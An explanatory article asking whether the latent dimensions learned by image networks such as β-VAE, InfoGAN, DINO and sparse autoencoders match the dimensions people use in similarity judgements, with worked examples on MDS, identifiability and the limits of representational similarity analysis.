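# Do the dimensions neural networks learn match the ones people use to judge similarity?

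## What would it mean for a network's dimensions to match human similarity judgements?

An artificial neural network that works on images converts each picture into a list of numbers. Researchers can often pick one number on the list, look at the pictures in which it is high, and name what those pictures share, such as roundness or redness. Psychologists have described human perception with lists of numbers for much longer, inferring them from people's reports of how alike things are. They have reason to ask whether the two kinds of list match because they would like to use networks as working models of human vision. Engineers have reason to ask because they hope that networks which group things as people do will be more dependable.

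### From a photograph to a point in a space

A computer stores a photograph of a lemon as a grid of coloured dots. If the grid is 200 by 200 and each dot has three colour values, the photograph is 120,000 numbers. These numbers are a poor guide to what the picture shows, since thousands of them change if the lemon moves slightly to the left. A neural network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from weighted combinations of the previous ones. Training adjusts the weights until the network does some job well, such as naming the object or redrawing the picture from a short code. Researchers then treat the values in one layer as the network's description of the image. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgements with a layer of VGG-16, a network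 that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 labelled categories. That layer has 4,096 values per image.

If we treat each value the network computes for an image as a coordinate, the image is a point in the network's latent space. Each coordinate, or more loosely any direction through the space, is a latent dimension. These dimensions are called latent because nobody specified them in advance.

Suppose a network has only two latent dimensions, one running from green fruit to yellow fruit and the other from round to long. A lime might sit at (1, 2), a lemon at (4, 3) and a banana at (4, 9). The straight-line distance from lime to lemon is the square root of 3² + 1², or about 3.2, compared with 6 from lemon to banana and about 7.6 from lime to banana. If closer points count as more similar, the lime and the lemon belong together and the banana is the odd one out. Most people would presumably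 agree, but they might group the lime with the lemon because both are sour or because both are citrus fruits. The network and the people would then have reached the same answer from different properties.

### Similarity as distance in the mind

The idea that human judgements also have a geometry comes mainly from the psychologist Roger Shepard. In *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, Shepard (1987) defined a psychological space by what people and animals do. For example, someone who learns that one berry is bitter will expect the same of another berry with some probability. Shepard set the distances between items so that this probability always falls in the same way as distance grows. The fall is close to exponential, so each further step of distance cuts the probability by the same proportion. He also found that distance could be measured in one of two ways,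 depending on how the dimensions relate to each other: the straight line used above, or the "city-block" distance, which adds up the differences, so that lime and lemon are 3 + 1 = 4 apart.

Some researchers dispute that similarity is a distance. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, collect the standard counterexamples. Distance is symmetric, yet people may judge Korea to be more like China than China is like Korea. A cat and a dog can also seem more alike once a bird is added to the comparison. Defenders answer that the weight of each dimension can shift with the task, the surrounding items and the order of presentation. This accommodates the counterexamples, but the more freely the weights can shift, the fewer judgements could count against the model. *The Limited Place in Cognitive Space* goes further and argues that psychology and neuroscience rely on too narrow a range of similarity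 models, especially distance models. So researchers who compare a network with a "human space" are comparing it with a contested model of human similarity judgements.

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, built a theory of concepts on the same geometry. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) describes a conceptual space as made up of "quality dimensions", such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch, along which people find things alike or different. A natural concept is a convex region of the space, meaning that if two objects both count as lemons, anything that lies between them does too.

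Gärdenfors distinguishes psychological dimensions from scientific ones. For example, when the lowest frequency is removed from a complex tone, listeners still hear the pitch of that frequency, so a physicist could not determine the pitch they hear from the lowest frequency left in the sound. He argues that when the aim is to explain minds, the structure of the dimensions must come from measurements of perception rather than from a realistic description of the world. By that standard, a regularity that a network finds in photographs describes only the photographs until someone tests whether people use it too.

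Johannesson (1996), in *Obtaining Psychologically Motivated Spaces with MDS*, uses a looser working definition, in which psychological dimensions are those one could use to describe people's similarity ratings. A set of axes can describe the ratings very well without corresponding to anything the raters had in mind.

### Collecting the judgements

A judgement of overall similarity lets the person choose which properties to consider and how to weight them. If researchers instead ask for ratings of sweetness, size and so on, the researchers have chosen the properties. Asking people which dimensions they use has another problem, which is that they may not know, as Johannesson points out. The drawback of overall judgements, as Kriegeskorte and Mur note, is that the properties behind them stay hidden and researchers have to infer them.

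The traditional method is to ask people to rate the similarity of every pair of items. With n items there are (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 10 items need 45 ratings and 100 need 4,950. Even 12 items, or 66 pairs, may take a participant five to ten minutes, according to *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories*, a study of rock pictures. Over a long session, people get tired and their sense of what a "7" means can drift.

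Sorting is much faster because participants place each item only once, grouping the items into as many piles as they like. However, one person's sorting shows only whether two items were put in the same pile. *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning* explains that pooling many people's piles turns these yes-or-no results into graded values.

In a spatial arrangement task, participants drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different they seem. They express several judgements with each move. But the screen has only two dimensions, so a person can't separate fruit by colour, size and taste independently in one arrangement. Kriegeskorte and Mur address this by having people arrange many subsets of the pictures and combining the results.

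In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and choose the one least like the other two. Their choice depends on which items appear together. They may group a lime with a lemon when the third item is a banana, but with a green apple when the apple replaces the banana. Mahner and colleagues used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects, which cover fewer than one in two hundred of the roughly 1.06 billion possible threesomes, so researchers need a model to predict the rest. Some researchers avoid explicit judgements and measure how often people confuse two items, or how long they take to tell them apart.

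People's similarity judgements depend on their instructions as well as the task. In *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, participants were told to arrange objects by visual appearance and ignore what the objects were for. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged the same 190 object concepts by how they look, what they are for, or where one would find them. Asking whether a network's dimensions match the human ones therefore requires specifying which kind of similarity people judged.

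All these tasks can yield a table of similarities, which *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes as the input to multidimensional scaling (MDS). Given such a table and a chosen number of dimensions, MDS places each item as a point so that the distances between points match the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. This is like drawing a map of cities from the distances between them.

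In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) mapped ordinary photographs using existing similarity ratings. They took ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, of every pair among 120 pictures of fruit, and did the same for animals and vegetables. On the fruit map, colour forms a recognisable axis, and citrus fruits and berries occupy their own areas. They also asked 2,406 new participants a question closer to Shepard's: if the fruit on the left has a certain (fictitious) enzyme, how likely is it that the fruit on the right has it too?

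An exponential curve closely fit the relation between distance and judgement, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise. Some of that fit was built in, because MDS had positioned the points to match the same judgements, so the informative part is the shape of the curve. Similarity ratings and enzyme judgements correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruit and only 0.36 for vegetables, so people evidently do not rely on one fixed set of similarities for every question.

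### The objection of 2018

MDS places only the items that people have judged, so it cannot place a new photograph. A trained network can, which gave researchers who wanted conceptual spaces for use in AI a reason to let networks find the dimensions.

In *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks*, Bechberger and Kypridemou (2018) considered two kinds of network that learn from unlabelled images and whose dimensions often have a recognisable meaning. On handwritten digits, for example, one network's dimensions corresponded to which digit it was, how far it leaned and how thick the strokes were. They wrote that such dimensions might be useful for AI but "cannot claim any psychological validity". They proposed using human similarity data in the training, and tried this on a small scale.

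A dimension is psychologically valid here if people's minds use it and behavioural evidence shows that they do. Read literally, the 2018 sentence means that the way the network learned gives no grounds for calling its dimensions psychological, because the learning used no human judgements. The dimensions could still be the ones people use, since a network and a child both encounter fruit that varies in colour and length and could arrive at the same dimensions independently.

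Bechberger and Kypridemou give one reason to expect a mismatch. A network that learns to reconstruct images will probably encode how things look, whereas people may also draw on what they know, such as how soft an object would feel or what it is for. Experiments can test this prediction.

### Four claims under one name

When someone says that a network's dimensions "match" human judgement, they may mean any of four things:

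1. The network gives the same similarities as people.
2. Its space contains the information people use.
3. Its own axes are the human axes.
4. People's minds use those axes in judging.

Agreement on similarities is the easiest to measure. Researchers compute one table of similarities from the network and one from people, then correlate the two. Mahner and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16. They also found that the network and people used quite different dimensions to reach the same answer in a sizable fraction of odd-one-out choices.

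How can a network agree with people and lack the information they use? Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, have an example about brains that carries over. An experimenter wants to know whether some neural response represents the ripeness of apples, but uses a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not. A response to colour alone will then look like a response to ripeness. They define the sensitivity of a response *r* to a feature *s* as

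I(s; r) / H(s)

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand and I(s; r) is the part of it that the response removes. If half the apples are ripe, and every ripe one is red and every unripe one green, a pure colour response scores 1, the maximum. Switch to a variety in which colour and ripeness are unrelated and the same response scores 0. A network that registers only colour could likewise reproduce the judgements of people who care about ripeness, right up to the first ripe green apple. Gärdenfors himself observes that ripeness and colour vary together in the space of fruits, so this is not a contrived worry.

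A network may contain the same information as people's dimensions but represent it along different axes. Instead of one dimension for colour and one for length, it might have one that rises with both and another that rises with colour and falls with length. Together, these two dimensions determine colour and length, but neither measures colour or length alone.

People can also perceive a property without using it to judge similarity. They can see that a digit leans to the right, for example, and still give the lean no weight when they say which digits are alike. Pohl and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call a response functional only if later processing draws on it. They point out that a brain area may carry information about ripeness merely because activity spills over from a neighbouring area, without playing any part in the decision to eat. Likewise, an axis can describe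 people's similarity ratings merely because it correlates with the property they do use. Such an axis would meet Johannesson's working definition but would not be psychologically valid in the sense above.

Each claim about the mind is stronger than the one before, but the later claims do not always imply the earlier ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two representations with the same axes can have arbitrarily different similarity tables if they contain different numbers of copies of each axis. If the network in the three-fruit example has ten copies of its green-to-yellow dimension and one of length, lime and lemon are about 9.5 apart while lemon and banana are still 6 apart. The lime becomes the odd one out, although no axis has changed its meaning.

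A network's similarity table can also be a poor guide to the function it computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and finds that for some types of solution the correlation between tables varies unpredictably, even between networks that compute the same function. The correlation reliably reflects shared function only when constraints force a unique table.

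A correlation between similarities, high or low, therefore does not show whether a network and people share axes. Comparing similarity tables tests whether the similarities match. Checking that a readout still works on new images tests whether the network contains the information, and comparing dimensions one at a time tests whether the axes match. Showing that people use a dimension requires experiments in which changing it changes their judgements.

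## How does a network find dimensions in images without labels?

A network that learns without labels still needs a training task, which can be built from the images themselves. For example, it might have to reduce an image to a short list of numbers and redraw it from them, or produce matching lists for two crops of the same photograph. Many sets of dimensions usually work equally well for such a task. If a method regularly produces separate dimensions for colour and length rather than mixtures of the two, something in the method or the images must favour the separate ones.

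### Redrawing an image from noisy values

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that train together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of latent values, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from that list. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also adds noise to the list. The β-VAE is a VAE with an adjustable penalty, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) set out in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*. It handles each image in three steps:

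1. For each latent dimension *i*, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ².
2. The program draws a random number εᵢ from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) and computes zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ.
3. The decoder receives only the values zᵢ and draws a picture from them.

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

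Here x is the image and z is the list of latent values. The encoder's means and variances define q(z|x), the distribution from which the program draws z. The decoder defines p(x|z), the probability of the original image given those values, and E is the average over the random draws. The first term is the expected reconstruction log-likelihood, which is high when the redrawn picture is close to the original. The prior p(z) is a distribution that researchers fix in advance, normally a separate standard bell curve for each latent. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

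With these choices the divergence has a simple form:

D_KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image is pure noise and adds no penalty. For a latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty before multiplying by β is about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). If β is 4, the penalty becomes 9.2 nats, so using such a precise value improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction log-likelihood by more than this penalty.

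The penalty limits how much information the latents can carry, so the network prioritizes the factors that most improve the redrawn picture. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* by giving a simplified model the true factors behind pictures of plain shapes and slowly raising the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, the redrawn pictures showed only where the shape was. Its size appeared by 7.3 nats, its identity by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position came first because a shape redrawn a few pixels off scores very poorly.

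Burgess and colleagues suggested that each factor gets its own latent because of the noise in the latents. The encoder sets a separate noise level for each latent, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the others, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix.

Suppose a good picture requires the shape's position to within 0.1 but its size only to within 0.5. If one latent holds position and the other holds size, their σ values can be 0.1 and 0.5, and the part of the divergence that depends on noise is about 2.1 nats. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, one latent holds a sum of position and size and the other holds a difference. Noise in either latent then blurs both properties, so both need σ = 0.1, and this part of the divergence rises to 3.6 nats. The extra 1.5 nats come from encoding size more precisely than the picture really requires, and a larger β penalizes them more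 heavily.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) worked out the general case in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. Without the diagonal restriction, rotating the latent space would not change the objective's value. The restriction makes the objective favour latents that each change the picture in a different way, much as principal component analysis (PCA) picks out the separate directions in which data vary most. The researchers assume that engineers adopted the restriction because it made the calculations manageable, hence the "accident" in the title.

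By this argument, two factors that need equal precision could still mix, but in practice they often stay separate. Higgins and colleagues trained a network with ten latents and β = 4 on 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares. Two latents came to follow horizontal and vertical position, one followed size and two followed rotation, while the other five remained noise. Higgins and colleagues found that it was very common for latents to match human intuition in this way, but "not guaranteed". When β was too low or too high, the latents mixed the factors.

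Researchers call a representation disentangled if each latent tracks one factor by which the data vary. A β-VAE that achieves this usually produces blurrier images, because its tight limit on information removes fine detail. Burgess and colleagues reduced the blur by letting the latents carry almost no information at first and more as training went on, which gave both separate factors and good images.

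### InfoGAN and the handwritten digits

InfoGAN, which Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *InfoGAN*, learns by producing new images. It builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In an ordinary GAN, the generator may use its random numbers in any tangled way. Chen and colleagues split them into plain noise z and a short code c, and trained the generator G and the discriminator D on

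min over G, max over D: V(D, G) − λ · I(c; G(z, c))

V(D, G) is high when the discriminator distinguishes real images from generated ones, and λ is a weight. The last term is the mutual information I from the ripeness example. Here it measures how much seeing the image G(z, c) reduces uncertainty about the code, so the term rewards images from which the code can be recovered. Mutual information is hard to compute exactly, so another network predicts the code from the image, and the quality of its predictions gives a lower bound.

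For the handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten categories and two continuous codes running from −1 to 1. The categories largely came to correspond to the ten digits. Once someone had matched each category to a digit, the code classified digits with a 5% error rate. One continuous code controlled the digit's slant and the other its width, and the stroke thickness adjusted so that the digit still looked natural.

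The researchers used no labels in training, but they knew there were ten digits when they chose ten categories. Bechberger and Kypridemou list choosing the size of the latent representation as a practical weakness of both methods, because it takes either good prior knowledge or a lot of manual tuning.

The mutual information also doesn't determine which properties the codes control. If each continuous code controlled a different blend of slant and width, an observer could still work out both codes from the image, so the mutual information could be just as high.

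### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn disentangled dimensions without labels unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

Their theorem shows that, for any set of two or more statistically independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which each component of f(z) depends on every factor in z, but f(z) as a whole has the same probability distribution as z.

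For example, suppose the colour and length of fruit are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define a = (colour + length)/√2 and b = (colour − length)/√2. These mixtures are also independent and follow standard bell curves. One program could draw fruit from colour and length, and another could draw it from a and b by first converting them back to colour and length. Both would produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. A network that sees only the photographs cannot tell which program made them, so its dimensions must mix the factors used by at least one of the programs. A simple f works here because the joint distribution of two independent standard bell curves is the same in every direction, but the theorem also covers factors with other distributions, for which f is more complicated.

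Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods in practice by training more than 12,000 models. They used six variants of the VAE, seven sets of images and six settings of the penalty's strength, and trained every combination with 50 different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights. They then scored how well each model had separated the known factors.

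The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. The study also found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without the true factors. Settings picked using one score on one data set did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time when tested with a different score on a different data set. The scores also have flaws, which a later section covers. So two networks with the same design and training images can learn different dimensions, and it may be misleading to speak of "the" dimensions that a method finds.

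### Assumptions that might hold

Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show the task is impossible in practice. Real images may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) argues that the VAE family of methods works because of implicit biases in the data and in the way the networks learn.

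Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) identified one such bias in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. In the standard test images, the factors researchers have in mind happen to line up with the main ways in which the pixels vary. They altered every image slightly, changing the pattern of variation but keeping the factors the same. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to separate the factors, although a person would still have described the images the same way. These methods' success on the original images is therefore weak evidence that they would find the same factors in ordinary photographs.

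In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed defining factors by symmetries, which are changes that leave an object's identity intact. In their example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour. These changes form a mathematical group, which divides into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. A representation is disentangled with respect to that division if it splits into independent parts, each affected by only one subgroup.

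This definition settles some disputes. For instance, no representation can assign a solid object's rotations about three axes to three separate parts, because the result of turning the object about two different axes depends on the order of the turns. But the definition allows any set of axes within a part, and it doesn't determine which division to use. A group may divide in a way that mixes colour with position. Higgins and colleagues regard such a division as unnatural and hope that an agent could find the natural one by acting on the world and observing what stays the same.

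A more recent reply states conditions under which images alone are enough. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that a factor is something with its own separate effect on the image. Their main condition is that the effects of small changes in any two factors are orthogonal:

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

Here f is the process that turns factors into an image, and each derivative is the pattern of pixel changes that a small change in one factor causes. They also require every combination of factor values to be possible, even if some are rare. The factors need not be statistically independent. Temperature and altitude, for example, are correlated, but they meet this condition because one can heat a room on a mountain. Given these conditions and some technical ones, they prove that a model that fits the data must recover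 the factors, apart from their order and scale. This result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues because it adds the kind of assumption that the theorem showed to be necessary.

Simon and colleagues also tested why the β-VAE works by replacing its diagonal noise with a more flexible kind and keeping the rest of the objective the same. On pictures of coloured solid shapes, an average disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18, which supports the explanation that the diagonal noise causes the disentanglement.

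It is less clear whether their conditions describe ordinary photographs. In the earlier example, an apple's colour always revealed its ripeness, so some combinations of colour and ripeness never occur and the proof doesn't apply. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) considers coarse values of the factors instead of exact ones, and proves that they can be recovered if the factors' probability density has independent abrupt jumps. Someone would also have to check whether that assumption holds in the real world.

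### Features without readable axes

Most large vision models that learn without labels are not trained to find separate factors. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes how Meta's DINO family, a prominent example, is trained. A "student" network receives small crops of an image, a "teacher" network receives larger ones, and the student learns to produce the same output as the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. To match the teacher's output, the student must respond to whatever the crops have in common, which often includes the kind of object they show.

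The third version, which Siméoni (2025) presented in *DINOv3*, is meant to provide features for a wide range of tasks without human annotation. Its training set contains 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). The largest model has 6.7 billion adjustable weights and describes each small patch of an image with 4,096 numbers.

These numbers need not mean anything individually. For example, DINOv3's main new training term, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between pairs of patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the feature vectors themselves can still change. Rotating the entire space would preserve all of these similarities, so this term cannot determine the axes.

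### Extracting sparse directions

Researchers usually look for dimensions that people can interpret after a network has been trained without labels. They often can't treat each neuron as one dimension, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that a network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons.

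A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that searches for those directions. Its input is the vision model's description of a patch, a vector e. Its encoder multiplies e by learned weights and typically sets negative results to zero, which gives a much longer list of codes z₁, z₂ and so on. Its decoder rebuilds the description as a weighted sum of learned directions, ê = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, plus a constant. In the basic version, training minimises

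‖e − ê‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt description. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most codes to zero, and λ sets its strength. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest codes.

The penalty favours some axes over others. Suppose one patch differs from the average only in colour, at (3, 0), and another only in length, at (0, 2). With separate axes for colour and length, their penalties are 3 and 2. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each patch two non-zero codes and raises the penalties to about 4.2 and 2.8. But if most patches differ in both ways at once, as at (3, 2), the penalty is 5 on the separate axes and only about 4.2 on the turned ones. Which axes the penalty favours therefore depends on which properties tend to occur alone in the training images.

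Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. The version they used describes each image patch with 768 numbers. They extracted 32,000 directions from these descriptions and allowed at most eight to be active for any one patch. Standard sparse autoencoders tend to find different directions each time they are trained. To prevent this, the team required every direction to be a weighted average of the model's descriptions of real images. The directions accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the model's descriptions.

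Some directions are easy to describe, such as those for the edges of objects or the soft shadows that indicate depth. Others are stranger. One that matters for recognising rabbits is active almost everywhere in the picture except on the rabbit. It becomes inactive when the researchers mask the rabbit, so it doesn't just detect background. Fel and colleagues interpret it as "not the object, but the object exists". They also found pairs of nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Because their codes cannot be negative, what a psychologist might treat as a single dimension of lightness can appear as two directions.

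According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers first used this kind of sparse coding on natural images, as a model of biological neurons. That history is a reason to compare sparse directions with human judgments, but it doesn't show that the two match. Chiaburu and colleagues note that a description can satisfy all the usual mathematical conditions, including sparsity, without its directions matching anything a person would recognise.

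### What fixes the axes

Three of these four methods favour some axes over others. In the β-VAE and the sparse autoencoder, the result depends heavily on what the images contain.

| Method | What training rewards | What favours particular axes |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Redrawing an image from noisy latents | Independent noise on each latent, a fixed prior, and how much each factor changes the pixels |
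| InfoGAN | Realistic images from which one can recover the code | The number and type of codes that researchers choose in advance |
| DINO models | Matching outputs for different crops of an image | No term that aims at readable axes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilding a model's features from a few directions | The sparsity penalty, and which properties occur alone in the images |

None of these objectives uses human judgements of similarity. People influence the outcome only indirectly, by taking the photographs and choosing the settings. The effect is easiest to see in the β-VAE, where a factor matters in proportion to how much it changes the pixels. Moving an apple across the picture changes thousands of pixels, while adding a small wormhole changes very few. Someone judging which apples are alike would probably ignore the position and notice the hole.

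## Why can two systems agree on similarities and still use different dimensions?

A network layer with 4,096 values and a set of similarity ratings have no numbers in common, so researchers cannot compare a network with a person coordinate by coordinate. They can compare how different each finds the same pairs of images. The standard method is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out the steps, which for any two systems come to this:

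1. Present the same items to both systems and record each system's response to each item.
2. For each system, compute how much the responses to every pair of items differ, and put the results in a table.
3. Correlate the matching entries of the two tables, counting each pair once.

A person's similarity judgements can go directly into their table. The correlation in step 3 is the RSA score, which Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used to compare people with VGG-16. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that researchers can compare tables without working out which unit in a network corresponds to which part of a brain. But the tables also leave out which axes each system uses.

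### Turning the axes

Suppose four objects differ only in size and brightness. One system represents them as (size, brightness), which gives A(0, 0), B(2, 0), C(0, 2) and D(2, 2). A second system uses (size + brightness)/√2 and (brightness − size)/√2 instead. This turns the axes by 45 degrees, and the objects become A(0, 0), B(1.41, −1.41), C(1.41, 1.41) and D(2.83, 0).

Before the turn, B and D tied for the highest value on the first axis, and A and C tied for the lowest. Now D is highest, B and C tie in the middle, and A is lowest. A researcher would call the original axis size and might call the new one conspicuousness, since big, bright objects score highest on it. Yet every straight-line (Euclidean) distance is unchanged; for example, A is still 2 from B and 2.83 from D. An RSA comparison based on these distances would therefore give the two systems a perfect score of 1.

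The same is true with any number of dimensions. Rotating a space means multiplying every point by an orthogonal matrix Q, which is a matrix for which QᵀQ = I. Here Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the matrix that leaves every point where it is. For any two points x and y,

(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy = x·y

so the dot product does not change. The squared Euclidean distance is x·x − 2x·y + y·y, which contains only dot products, so it does not change either.

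Testing more images doesn't solve this rotation problem, because the equation holds for every pair of points. Odd-one-out choices don't solve it either if they depend only on these distances.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with neurons. Each neuron supplies one axis of the space, and its tuning curve shows how strongly it responds to each stimulus. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains that rotating the space may swap tuning curves between neurons but usually produces new curves, each a mixture of the old ones. Two brain areas could therefore have the same distances between stimuli even if one concentrates its information in a few selective neurons and the other spreads it across many.

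One popular measure of the difference between two response patterns, 1 minus their correlation, is a partial exception. Calculating the correlation involves subtracting each pattern's average across units, and some rotations change that average and therefore the measure. With three or more units, however, infinitely many rotations change neither the average nor the measure.

City-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, does depend on the choice of axes:

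| Pairs | What differs | Straight-line distance, either description | City-block distance, original axes | City-block distance, turned axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, CD | Size | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| AC, BD | Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| AD, BC | Both | 2.83 | 4 | 2.83 |

If distance is the sum of the differences on each axis, known as city-block distance, A is twice as far from D as from B on the original axes but equally far from both on the turned axes. So if people add up differences in size and brightness, their judgements contain evidence about which axes they use. Shepard found that human judgements follow city-block distance for some dimensions and straight-line distance for others. The rotation problem is more serious for the second group, because turning the axes doesn't change straight-line distances.

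### The same dimensions with different weights

Two systems can also use the same dimensions and disagree on similarities. Suppose a person and a model both describe the four objects by size and brightness, on the original axes. The person computes dissimilarity as 1 × (difference in size)² + 0.1 × (difference in brightness)². The model uses the same formula with the weights reversed, so its dissimilarities depend mostly on brightness.

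| Pairs | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AB, CD | 4 | 0.4 |
| AC, BD | 0.4 | 4 |
| AD, BC | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Over the six pairs, the two sets of squared distances correlate at about −0.34. The model and the person use identical dimensions, but someone who saw only this score would probably conclude that they have little in common. Adding copies of a dimension has the same effect as increasing its weight.

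A high RSA score therefore does not show that two systems share dimensions, and a low score does not rule it out.

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, give a similar example. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to one signal and 1% to another, and a second system does the reverse. They score as very dissimilar under RSA, though they represent the same information. They score as identical under regression, which fits weights to predict one system's responses from the other's. Predicting similarity judgements requires knowing how heavily each system weights each signal, since this affects every judgement, but the same weighting could mislead someone who wants to know whether the dimensions match. Fitting the weights first avoids this problem, but Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that even linear regression can be too flexible.

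The score also depends on the type of correlation. The figure of −0.34 is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. A rank correlation, which considers only the order of the entries, gives +0.5 for the same two tables, because the person and the model agree that AD and BC are the most different pairs. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often use rank correlations when they cannot assume a linear relationship between the tables. That is reasonable, but here the choice determines whether the person and the model appear to agree. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA cannot establish that a network recognizes objects the way people do, because RSA allows different similarity measures.

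### Similar tables from different properties

In the rotation example, both systems had the same information about size and brightness. Two systems can also produce similar tables when they respond to entirely different properties, for example if one responds to the colour of apples and the other to their ripeness.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that registers only how surfaces reflect light and another that registers only shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and round, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both respects. If surface and shape vary together like this across the whole set of images, the two systems will have similar tables of pairwise similarities. They call this a "mimic effect".

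They tested the idea by training copies of VGG-16 to sort small photographs into ten categories. One copy learned from ordinary photographs. Another learned from photographs in which they had altered a single pixel, whose position indicated the category. They chose the positions so that categories the first network treated as similar had pixels close together. The second network sorted photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than chance when it was absent, so it had evidently learned to rely on the pixel and ignore the object. Yet on images that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as the score between two normally trained ones.

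They then compared networks with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch added to each image matched the monkeys' similarity table as well as a network trained on normal images.

In these experiments, the researchers arranged the pixels and patches to fit the table they wanted to match, so one could object that the results were rigged. Dujmović and colleagues therefore ran another test, with recordings from human IT cortex, in which the positions followed only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and within the animate group, pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. The pixel-reading network again matched the brain recordings as well as a network trained on natural images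 did. When the pixels were in random positions, the match was significantly worse.

In ordinary photographs, cats and dogs probably resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, whether one compares shape, colour or texture. Systems that rely on different properties could therefore all separate animals from vehicles and agree on many of the similarities. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are likely as well as possible, but their experiments show more firmly that such mistakes can happen than that they are likely. A network that relies on a pixel planted in the images can score as well as an ordinary network, but this does not show that the ordinary network scores well because of a confound. As they acknowledge, showing that would require finding the confound, which is difficult in photographs that vary in so many ways.

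Researchers often describe networks with high RSA scores as good models of biological vision, but *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* points out that networks fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology. Confounds might help explain this discrepancy.

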